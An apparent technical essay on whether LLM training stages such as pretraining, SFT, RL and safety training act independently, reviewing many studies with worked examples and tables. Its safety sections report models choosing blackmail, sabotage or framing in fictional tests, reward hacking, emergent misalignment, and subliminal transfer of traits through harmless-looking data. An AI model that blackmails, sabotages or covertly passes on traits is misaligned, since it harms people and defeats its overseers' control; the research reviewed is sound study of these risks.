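In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that the later stage must undo some of what the earlier one achieved, whichever comes first, and they give a theorem for each order.

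For SFT followed by RL, let p be the distribution of answers in the SFT data, and suppose that SFT fits it exactly. RL then turns p(y | x) into p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Taking minus the logarithm and averaging over the SFT data shows that the SFT loss has gone up by

C₁ = E[log Z(x) − r(x, y)/β].

Niu and colleagues prove with Jensen's inequality that C₁ cannot be negative. A shorter proof is that C₁ is the KL divergence of the new policy from p, and a KL divergence is never negative. An exact fit has the lowest possible SFT loss, so any change, from RL or anything else, can only raise the loss or leave it the same.

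C₁ is zero when, for each prompt, all the answers in the SFT data have the same reward. For example, the dataset that Limozin and colleagues used leaves out solutions that an automatic checker marked as wrong. A model that fitted such data exactly would already get the maximum reward if answers were scored only as right or wrong, so exact RL would leave it unchanged. If only half the answers in the data are right and β = 0.5, C₁ is 0.43.

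The theorem's conclusion depends on the exact fit. Suppose each prompt has one right answer, the SFT data always give it, and SFT stops when the model is right 60% of the time. RL with β = 0.5 then raises this to 92% and lowers the SFT loss from 0.51 to 0.09, so it improves the fit to the SFT data. Real SFT stages stop well short of an exact fit, so we cannot use the theorem to predict whether RL will raise or lower the SFT loss.

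For RL followed by SFT, Niu and colleagues assume that SFT moves the policy to an average KL divergence of at least a from the RL policy. They also assume a growth condition, under which any other policy near the RL policy earns an average reward lower by at least λ times its KL divergence from the RL policy, for some λ > 0. Together, these assumptions imply that SFT lowers the average reward by at least aλ.

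The proof depends almost entirely on the growth condition, which Niu and colleagues assert without deriving. KL-regularised RL maximises the reward minus a penalty, so the reward itself can usually still rise, contrary to their justification that the RL policy maximises the reward nearby. In the earlier example, RL with β = 0.5 raised a policy from 10% right answers to 45%. If SFT on correct answers then raises it to 90%, the policy has moved a long way from the RL policy and its average reward has doubled. Niu and colleagues also prove a weaker result for small SFT updates, but it allows the reward to rise and only limits by how much.

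A version of the theorem does hold for the penalised objective. As in the earlier derivation of the exact solution, any policy π falls short of the best possible value by exactly β times its KL divergence from the RL policy, so SFT must lower the objective by at least aβ. In the example, the reward rises by 0.45 while the penalised objective falls by 0.23. A developer who included the penalty only to keep training stable would still be happy with this result, because the reward is higher.

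Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, in both orders to judge whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable. When RL followed SFT, the SFT loss on test data jumped and eventually rose above that of the original model. When SFT followed RL, the average reward dropped sharply and ended at 0.343, below the 0.385 measured before any training. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so these rewards correspond to accuracies of about 67% and 69%.

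The results agree with the theorems' conclusions, but the experiment does not measure how much the order matters, because Niu and colleagues report the loss for one pipeline and the reward for the other. They also don't report the reward after SFT alone. If SFT alone would have left the model at 67%, the reversed pipeline shows only that the last stage determines the result.

In both theorems, optimising one objective makes another worse, which is compatible with full modularity. The proof for SFT followed by RL even depends on modularity, because it applies the standard formula for exact RL to whatever policy SFT produces. If replacing the SFT stage changed that formula, the proof would fail.

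## Stages built from one another's outputs

In most of the experiments so far, a later stage used the same data and settings whatever came before it. Developers rarely work that way. They train reward models on answers from the model that RL will update, fill fine-tuning sets with the output of RL-trained models, and pick settings after looking at a checkpoint. If they then replace an early stage, the inputs to the later ones are out of date, and they have to decide whether to remake them.

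Suppose D_5, the data for stage 5, is a file of answers generated by the checkpoint θ_3. The graph then has an arrow from θ_3 to D_5, which a simple chain lacks. Informational independence also fails for the finished operator O_5, which is the program F_5 with its data and settings filled in, because anyone who had the earlier stages could rerun them and regenerate much of the file. Modularity depends on whether the developer regenerates the file after replacing stage 3. If they keep the old file, O_5 still does the same thing to any given checkpoint. If they make a new one, O_5 changes along with stage 3, so the finished operators are not modular. F_5, which accepts any data, is the same in both cases.

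### Reward models and the policies they train

InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, had several such arrows in its pipeline. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors wrote example answers for SFT, then ranked answers that came mostly from SFT models, with some from models already trained with RL. The team trained a reward model on these rankings, starting from SFT weights. Most of the prompts came from people trying out an earlier InstructGPT. For the first version, contractors had to write the prompts because users seldom sent instructions to the original GPT-3.

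A reward model's accuracy depends on whose answers it learns from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several reward models for a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, using a stronger reward model in place of human judges. A reward model trained on pairs of the policy's own answers ranked 66% of such pairs correctly, compared with 59% for one trained on a public dataset of other models' answers. On pairs from the public dataset, the first ranked 63% correctly and the second 76%. So a developer who replaces the SFT model and collects new comparisons of the new model's answers will get a different reward model, even with the same judges.

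The same reward model can also work well for one policy and badly for another. RL learns from differences between the scores of a policy's answers. Suppose a reward model gives one answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0. If the policy writes that answer with probability p, the variance of its scores is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for p = 0.5 and about 0.001 for p = 0.001. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −⅓. Other things being equal, this minimum time is about six times as long for p = 0.001 as for p = 0.5. They also construct two reward models and two groups of policies with equal true reward, using simplified policies that store a separate number for each answer. Each reward model trains one group quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly. In their experiments with four public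 reward models, the best one differed from policy to policy.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a test of such mismatches. The policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT (a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B), averaged 54.1 over nine tests before RL. The table covers the reward models trained with one learning rate and one pass over the preference data. "Best of 16" means that the policy generated 16 answers and the reward model picked one. This involved no RL and used a different set of tests. Where two reward models had the same description, the table shows both results.

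| Reward model started from | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | Policy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.1, 60.0 | 53.0, 53.6 | 60.3, 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9, 72.9 | 55.7, 56.4 | 55.8, 54.5 |

The reward models that started from Llama Instruct were more accurate, even on this policy's own answers, but worse for training it. Llama Instruct and Tulu come from the same base model, so different fine-tuning was enough to cause the mismatch. Changing the weight of the KL penalty did not remove it. The cause is unclear, though reward models gave slightly higher scores to text from the model they started from, which may have contributed.

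*RewardBench 2* therefore advises developers to reuse the recipe for a good reward model instead of its weights. This is sensible, but a developer who follows the advice has to train a new reward model for every new SFT model, so the finished RL stage is no longer modular.

### A new base model with the old or a new reward model

In a hypothetical example, a lab replaces its pretraining stage and reruns SFT on the new base model. It then runs RL twice, once with its existing reward model and once with a new one built by the same recipe from the new SFT model's answers.

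| Base model | Reward model | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 70 |
| New | Old | 66 |
| New | Rebuilt | 78 |

The pretraining change has an effect of −4 if the reward model stays fixed and +8 if the lab remakes it. The −4 is a controlled direct effect, and the +8 is the total effect under the lab's usual practice.

A team that can't afford to collect new comparisons should use the −4 figure and keep the old base. A lab that always rebuilds its reward model should use the +8 figure when deciding whether to switch. Reporting only that "the new base scores 4 points lower after RLHF" would therefore mislead the lab, even though it is the right answer for the team.

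Neither number shows whether the new base is better, so the lab should also try the old base with the rebuilt reward model. It can't work out that score from the original three. If the combination scored 64, each base would do best with its own reward model, and the lab should switch both. If it scored 82, perhaps because the judges had become more careful, the rebuilt reward model would add 12 points to either base. The new base would then be 4 points worse with either reward model, so the lab should keep the old base and use the new reward model.

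### The reference policy

The KL penalty also makes the SFT policy a factor in the exact solution to RL. Although Niu and colleagues conclude from their theorems that developers should treat SFT and RL as one joint optimisation problem, the penalty violates neither modularity nor informational independence if the reference is a copy of the checkpoint that RL starts from. The RL program makes that copy from its own input by a fixed rule, like the version of stage B that squared whatever number it received, so the graph needs no further arrow.

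Informational independence fails when the reference file is left over from an earlier run, because the finished RL operator then contains a complete copy of an earlier model. The graph also has an extra arrow from the old checkpoint. Modularity still holds as long as the file stays the same. For example, suppose a developer replaces the SFT stage but forgets to replace the old SFT checkpoint that serves as the reference. Exact RL would produce the same policy as before, because its solution depends on the reference and not on the starting point, so the new SFT stage would appear to do nothing.

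Some developers update the reference during the stage, which loosens the penalty. DeepSeek replaced it with the current policy every 400 steps, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). If RL reached its exact optimum before each replacement, two rounds would multiply the policy by exp(r/β) twice, which has the same effect as halving β. In the hypothetical example with β = 0.5, a policy that starts at 10% right answers would reach 45% after one round and 86% after two. These updates happen within one stage, so they add no arrows between stages.

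### Fine-tuning data from an RL-trained model

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, was trained in a pipeline where SFT and RL stages repeatedly use each other's outputs. The pipeline starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the company had already used to make a chat model, DeepSeek-V3. The scores in the table come from *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

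| Checkpoint | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on V3-Base, without SFT | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | SFT on a few thousand R1-Zero solutions in a more readable form | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | RL, mainly on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | SFT on 804,745 examples, most of them from Dev2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general prompts | 79.8 | 87.6 |

For the larger SFT set, DeepSeek had Dev2 answer each reasoning prompt several times and kept the correct answers, except those that mixed languages or were hard to read. This gave about 600,000 examples. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions and similar tasks, and some came directly from V3's SFT data.

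V3 also rewrote R1-Zero's solutions for the first SFT set, judged some of Dev2's answers for the second, and compared pairs of answers to produce 66,000 preferences for a reward model. Replacing V3-Base could therefore change the final model through the starting weights, R1-Zero's solutions, and everything V3 wrote or judged.

The graph needs more arrows than a chain has. Informational independence also fails on a large scale. The reasoning examples contain about 4 billion tokens, and a short program could in principle regenerate most of that text from the earlier stages and all their random inputs. The SFT program itself, however, remains modular.

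These arrows make it hard to tell how much each stage contributed. AIME accuracy rose by 4 points from Dev2 to Dev3, but this gain from SFT may partly depend on the first RL stage, because most of the maths examples were Dev2's own correct answers. To measure what the first RL stage contributed, we could skip it and keep the 600,000 examples. The SFT data would then still contain much of what RL had taught the model, so the stage would look less useful than it was. Or we could skip it and collect new examples from Dev1, which would probably find fewer correct answers to hard problems. Guo and colleagues report the scores of successive checkpoints, but we cannot calculate either effect from these.

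### Choices made after looking at a checkpoint

Sometimes a checkpoint influences only a few settings. In the final RL stage, DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, from 1 to 0.7 because higher values produced incoherent text. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, where the reward rises without the answers getting better. Earlier, R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, although this slightly lowered performance.

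Developers can choose data in the same way. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of ways models help to train themselves, recommends reselecting post-training examples as the model's behaviour changes.

These choices add arrows from checkpoints to later settings and data. When the choice is a single number, informational independence is barely violated, because writing "0.7 instead of 1" takes very few bits, and a constant number of bits doesn't count under the formal definition. But a choice that carries little information can have a large effect. In the invented coding-test example, a yes-or-no decision about extra SFT cut the total effect of mid-training from 8 points to 4. If developers would choose differently for a different checkpoint, the finished operator is not modular, even if they change only a few bits.

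### Later models in earlier stages

A model can also influence a stage that normally comes before it. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ReMiT*, use an RL-trained model to decide which tokens matter most in mid-training. For each token, they take the log-probability that the RL model gives it, minus the log-probability from the model in training. They then subtract the average of this gap over the passage to get a number d, and multiply the token's loss by

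w = 2σ(d), limited to the range from 0.8 to 1.2,

where σ is the logistic function. If the RL model gives a token a probability of 50%, the model in training gives it 25%, and the average gap is 0.2, then d is about 0.49. The formula gives 1.24, which the limit reduces to 1.2. Tokens that the RL model predicts unusually well, often words like "therefore", thus count for more.

With 50 billion tokens of mid-training, this raised the average over ten benchmarks from 22.4 to 27.6 for OLMo-1B, from 41.1 to 43.0 for SmolLM3-3B, and from 36.8 to 38.6 for Youtu-LLM-2B. The OLMo model kept an advantage after both versions went through identical post-training. Training the model to copy the RL model's full distribution also helped at first, but that advantage faded in later stages.

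Mid-training now depends on an RL-trained model, which in turn depends on mid-training. This looks like a loop, but the two stages belong to different training cycles. Let P be the pretrained checkpoint, M_t the mid-trained checkpoint of cycle t, and R_t the RL-trained one. Leaving out data and settings,

M_t = F_mid(P, R_{t−1}, U_t)

R_t = F_RL(M_t, V_t),

where U_t and V_t are the random inputs. The causal order is R_0 → M_1 → R_1 → M_2, and no checkpoint is a cause of itself. Huang and colleagues ran a second round of this kind, using the RL model from the first, and the results improved again. Replacing R_1 can change M_2 but not M_1, so "the effect of RL on mid-training" has to specify the cycle. (If someone repeated the process until the models stopped changing and described only the final state, they would run into the same ambiguity as with the bathtub.)

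The extra arrow runs from R_{t−1} to M_t. The finished mid-training operator also contains a copy of R_{t−1}, so it is not informationally independent of the stages that produced it. Modularity holds as long as that copy stays fixed. A developer who replaces pretraining must again decide whether to keep the old RL model as the guide or train a new one.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) extends this to pretraining by using a post-trained model to rewrite the pretraining text and judge possible continuations. The loop is only apparent here too, because the post-trained model was trained before the model it helps pretrain.

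### Web text from earlier models

Such an arrow can arise without anyone planning it. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some pages contained many answers by OpenAI models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. OpenAI's fine-tuning stages may therefore be among the causes of DeepSeek's pretraining data.

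Training a base model on a chatbot's answers violates only the assumption that the graph has no further arrows. Modularity still holds, because next-token prediction works the same way whoever wrote the text. Within DeepSeek's pipeline, training on these answers also does not make the stages informationally dependent. The extra arrows matter when we compare companies, because two base models that learned from the same chatbot's answers can resemble each other for reasons that appear in neither company's training script.

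It also affects what we can conclude from R1-Zero, which learned to reason through RL without any SFT. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematical and code-related text, including worked reasoning, which helped the base model produce solutions for RL to reinforce. Some of that reasoning may have come from models that had themselves been through SFT and RL. The paper doesn't give the share of model-generated reasoning, and there is no version of the web without it to train on for comparison, so we don't know how much it helped.

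### Adding the missing arrows

We can restore a modular model by including these arrows. In the example with the new base, let S be the SFT checkpoint, W the reward model, and V the judges and other chance inputs. Then

W = ρ(S, V),

where ρ is the lab's rule for building a reward model. The RL program takes S and W as inputs and never changes. If we replace pretraining and leave ρ alone, the model gives 78. If we also replace ρ with the old reward model, it gives 66. One SCM produces both answers, and every mechanism in it can change separately.

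The drawback is that we now have to know ρ. This may be manageable for a reward model, because the rule could be as simple as "collect 30,000 comparisons of the new model's answers and train with the old settings". ρ is harder to know for choices like DeepSeek's temperature. We know what the staff did when one checkpoint produced incoherent text, but not what they would have done with a checkpoint that was coherent but repetitive.

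Software can make the rule explicit. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) describes a system that examines a model's errors, looks for suitable methods, prepares data and runs the next round of training. In 24 hours on the equivalent of eight GPUs, it raised scores by an average of 18 points for base models and 12 for instruction-tuned ones across 11 tasks. We could give such a system a checkpoint from a different pretraining stage and see what it chooses, which we can't do with a team that has already seen the original results. But generative models make the system's choices, so they become part of ρ, and we would need several runs to see how much the choices vary.

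The rule may also fail to be autonomous. A lab that has rebuilt its reward model for every previous base might stop doing so if the next base costs ten times as much and leaves no money for judges. Replacing pretraining would then change ρ as well, and a rule inferred from past choices would fail in the same way as Haavelmo's pedal curve. We could add the budget as a variable, but then we would need a rule for how managers set it. A lab can avoid much of this problem by writing down what it will remake, and how, before it trains the new base.

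## Safety training and what came before it

A lab with a new base model may hope to reuse its existing safety training recipe. If safety training works independently of the training that came before it, the recipe should have the same effect on the new model as it had on the last one.

Suppose one base model misbehaves in 40% of test scenarios and another in 20%. A layer that lowers every model's rate by 10 percentage points would leave them at 30% and 10%, so the gap between them would stay the same. If both end at 5% instead, safety training lowered one rate by 35 points and the other by 15, which is an interaction on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. A constant layer should preserve earlier differences in full, so safety training that erases the effects of pretraining is not a constant layer either.

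Neither outcome would be evidence against modularity. None of the experiments below shows that replacing pretraining changes the effect of safety training on a given checkpoint.

### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, compared two ways of keeping knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model's answers. One was to filter the training data. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For the most heavily filtered version, they removed every document that contained several terms from a list based on biology papers. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, so they repeated some of the remaining text to keep the amount of training the same.

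The other was circuit breaking, which developers apply after pretraining. It trains small add-on matrices so that text about dangerous biology no longer produces the same internal activity as before, while activity on harmless text stays the same.

Filtering and circuit breaking did about equally well at first. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned both kinds of model on general Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. The effect of fine-tuning therefore depended on the method, an interaction that holds on any scale. The circuit-broken model had apparently kept the knowledge but been unable to use it. SFT checkpoints with similar scores can likewise differ in ways that show up only after RL.

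The filtered models also resisted deliberate attacks of up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. That is still a small amount of training for a determined attacker, though good data may be hard to get. The biology dataset and its companion test sets reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

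Filtering has a different weakness. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it, while the circuit-broken models mostly could not. Combining the two methods therefore protected better than either alone, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the passage.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) fits this view. Base models that saw only safe text were the least safe under ordinary sampling. The safest models received their first safety interventions 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and they also seemed to keep more of their safety through later harmless fine-tuning.

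### Stories about AI in the training data

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on the text about AI in its training data. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in such text. For two of them, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. Each model then answered questions by choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the "article" questions but not those in the "textbook" questions. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning.

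| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 |

Each question had two options, so guessing would give 50%, and the model trained on stories of bad behaviour may have had no clear preference. The drop to 9% is much harder to explain by guessing.

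All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, including about 176,000 safety examples. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one with stories of good behaviour 9%. The gap between them had shrunk from 36 points to 25, or from 2.1 to 1.7 in log-odds. Most of the effect of pretraining persisted, but there was also an interaction. (Some of the shrinkage may come from the system prompt, which the base models did not have.)

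Post-training reduced misaligned choices in the worst base models but slightly increased them in the best one. Tice and colleagues attribute the increase to safety data that covered toxic or dangerous requests but not deception or power-seeking. After post-training, the model whose training data included stories of bad behaviour did better than the one trained on ordinary text, although it had done no better before. This reversal may depend on timing, since other models that received such stories late in training stayed worse after post-training. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, and Tice and colleagues did not repeat any with a different seed, so the smaller differences could be noise.

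The good stories still helped when they were added only in the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, 15.2% of the model's choices were misaligned, compared with 13.2% when the stories were added throughout.

The main counter-evidence comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), which tested the same kind of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One version trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then had SFT and RL on maths, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

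The three versions still scored in the expected order on Tice's questions, but closer together. In most of the chat tests, the versions trained on good and bad behaviour scored about the same. Their average scores also did not differ significantly in tests where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI attributes the fading partly to the RL and partly to how much these tests differ from the documents. To the extent that RL caused it, a later stage removed an effect of an earlier one, so the stages interacted.

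In the chat tests, the model behaved at least as well after training on either kind of document as it did without any. Together with the reversal in Tice's experiments, this suggests that training on documents about misbehaviour can make it easier for later training to discourage that behaviour. OpenAI offers this as a hypothesis. If it is correct, the documents' main effect would be to change what RL does.

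In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that earlier training had more lasting effects. They trained Anthropic's Claude models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the company's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave. In one experiment, this cut the rate at which a model blackmailed someone in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%. In another, they ran RL on four versions of a small Claude model, using tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The three versions that had already trained on constitutional documents kept their advantage over the fourth throughout RL.

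Kutasov and colleagues say that the documents "interact positively" with RL. Whether this is strictly an interaction may depend on the scale used to measure misbehaviour, since the models trained on the documents already misbehaved less before RL.

The two companies' results are compatible, because both the documents and the RL differed. Anthropic's RL rewarded the behaviour that its documents had encouraged, whereas OpenAI's RL was unrelated to the behaviour its documents had encouraged. A fairer test of persistence would be to train a model on Anthropic's documents and then give it a long run of RL on maths and code. Anthropic notes that in a later project, where AI agents devised the alignment training, it did not test whether the gains survive extensive RL on other tasks.

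### How far safety training reaches

Safety training can also fail to generalise within a single model, changing behaviour only in situations like those it covered. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios that made blackmail, sabotage or framing someone look useful.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
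|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with explicit ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar scenarios, with explicit ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two datasets gave about the same score, but the model trained on advice did better on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. These comparisons show that a low score on one test is a poor summary of what safety training did. They are not evidence of interaction with pretraining, because they concern different versions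 of the safety stage.

A model's behavior in situations that safety training doesn't cover may depend on pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned in pretraining about AIs in stories. If so, the effects of pretraining persist wherever safety training leaves a gap, and a new base model could behave like the old one on the safety tests but quite differently elsewhere.

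Anthropic's method of making the data comes closest here to a failure of modularity. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice and then revised it to fit the constitution. Without the revision, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of 1%. If a lab has each new model write its own safety data, changing the base model also changes the finished safety training stage, though not the training program, as happens with a rebuilt reward model.

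### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a fine-tuning effect that depends directly on the base model, and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then answers "cat" much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

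A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, which both start at zero. Its preference for high numbers is x + y, and its preference for cats is y. The teacher is a copy with y = 1, so it has a preference for cats and writes slightly higher numbers. A student with the original weights learns to match those numbers by lowering the loss ½(x + y − 1)². The slope of the loss is −1 for both weights at the start, so one step with a learning rate of 0.5 gives x = y = 0.5. The student now matches the teacher's numbers and has half the teacher's preference for cats.

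In a student from a different model, the preference for high numbers might be x − y. The same data and learning rate then give x = 0.5 and y = −0.5. This student also matches the numbers, but its preference for cats is lower than before.

Let v be the small change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on the training prompts with respect to its weights. If the student starts from the same weights, a small step to reduce the squared difference in outputs moves it by ηJᵀJv, where η is the step size. The dot product of this step with v is η|Jv|², which is never negative. So the student cannot move against the teacher's change, even if the prompts have nothing to do with the trait. This guarantee does not extend to a student that starts from different weights.

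Experiments with larger models mostly agree. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. The effect also extends to skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student got better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a student from another model family stayed at about 9.5%, the same as its control.

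This is a clear interaction, since the same fine-tuning data have a large effect on one base model and little or none on another. If a developer replaces the base model but keeps the old file of numbers, the trait will mostly not appear, but it may well return if a teacher built on the new base model generates a new file.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) separated several meanings of "the same base model" by using small Pythia models that differed in their initial weights, in the order of their pretraining data, or in both. The table shows how many students ended with a stronger preference than every control student, and the median gain among those that did.

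| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the lowest shares are well above chance, so a shared base model helps a great deal but isn't necessary. Some of the transfer between different Pythia models appeared only after the student had trained long enough to damage its general language ability.

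Tang and colleagues also paired teachers and students from different points in the same pretraining run. They multiplied one number for the teacher by one for the student and corrected for how close together the two checkpoints were. This predicted 90% to 97% of the variation in held-out pairs. As with doubling and tripling, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the only interaction left is the correction. Much of the dependence on the student's checkpoint therefore comes from how responsive that checkpoint is to any teacher.

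The training method also matters. When the student instead learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, models that shared a base no longer had a consistent advantage. These can include the probabilities of animal names, which give the student some direct information about the trait. When Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from the loss in one test with a larger student, almost no transfer remained.

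Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13% with an empty one, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues found subliminal learning when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary, but a developer should not expect the effect in every fine-tuning run.

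Training on a misaligned model's answers can make another model misaligned, even if those answers look harmless. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned a Llama model on bad advice or critiques until it gave misaligned answers 83% of the time. They then had it answer harmless prompts, removed any answers that looked misaligned, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy's rate of misaligned answers rose from 7% to 58%.

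### Emergent misalignment in different base models

Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour in many areas that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. Susceptibility varies widely between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently across seeds, and that larger models were more susceptible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight open models and finds no clear relation between susceptibility and size. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, while the most susceptible models were near the top of the scale.

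In both results, the effect of the narrow fine-tuning depends on what came before it. But the models differed in architecture, pretraining data and safety training, so we can't tell which earlier stage was responsible. The number of fine-tuning steps could also account for some of the variation. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the misalignment appears late, when the model has nearly finished learning the narrow task, and stopping early avoids it while keeping 93% of task performance on average. If the number of steps is fixed, models that learn faster will go further past that point.

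*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the starting checkpoint matters. A model's internal activity on the test questions, measured before narrow fine-tuning, helped predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

Askin and colleagues isolated the effect of pretraining in small models trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid, harmless answers, one of which they labelled "misaligned". They varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, trained every model to give the aligned answers, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers for one task in one domain. On the easiest task, misaligned answers in other domains rose by 15 to 18 points regardless of the pretraining share. On the hardest, the rise grew from about 7 points to 15 as that share increased. So even after alignment training, the pretraining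 data affected how far misaligned answers spread to other domains, at least for the hard task. Real pretraining may work differently. Tice and colleagues found that their stories about well-behaved AIs did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

Later training can also reverse misalignment. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned language models on good answers, most of the datasets brought misalignment close to zero, even when they covered a different task from the one that had caused it. This removes the earlier effect from the models' behaviour, though perhaps not from their weights. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, urge caution about such reversals. They repeatedly misaligned and realigned models, and found that the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers in the training data.

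Askin's repairs used SFT and distillation, and it is unclear whether RL would have the same effect. In OpenAI's experiment, RL on reasoning tasks improved scores on the standard questions for emergent misalignment. But those models had not first gone through narrow fine-tuning on bad examples, so we can't infer from this whether RL would repair a model that had.

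## Evidence that stages can be separated

A lab can test whether fine-tuning has the same effect on different base models by fine-tuning only one of them. It subtracts the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned version and adds the difference to another base model. If fine-tuning makes the same change to both models, the result should behave like a fine-tuned version of the second. This often works when the two base models are closely related. A similar test adds the change in output probabilities instead, which also allows transfer between models of different sizes.

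### The same change from a different start

Let F(θ) be the model that fine-tuning produces from the base θ. The test uses θ′ + (F(θ) − θ) as a stand-in for F(θ′), which assumes that

F(θ′) − θ′ = F(θ) − θ.

In the one-weight example, each step on dataset B removes a fifth of the weight's distance from −1. One step from 0 changes the weight by −0.2. Adding that change to a second base at 0.1 gives −0.1, while actually training for one step from 0.1 gives −0.12. After 50 steps, the transferred change gives −0.9 and real training gives −1. After k steps, the error is (1 − 0.8^k) times the distance between the bases, so it grows with both k and that distance. But if the bases differ only in a weight the stage neither uses nor changes, like y in the two-weight example, the transfer is exact however long the stage is.

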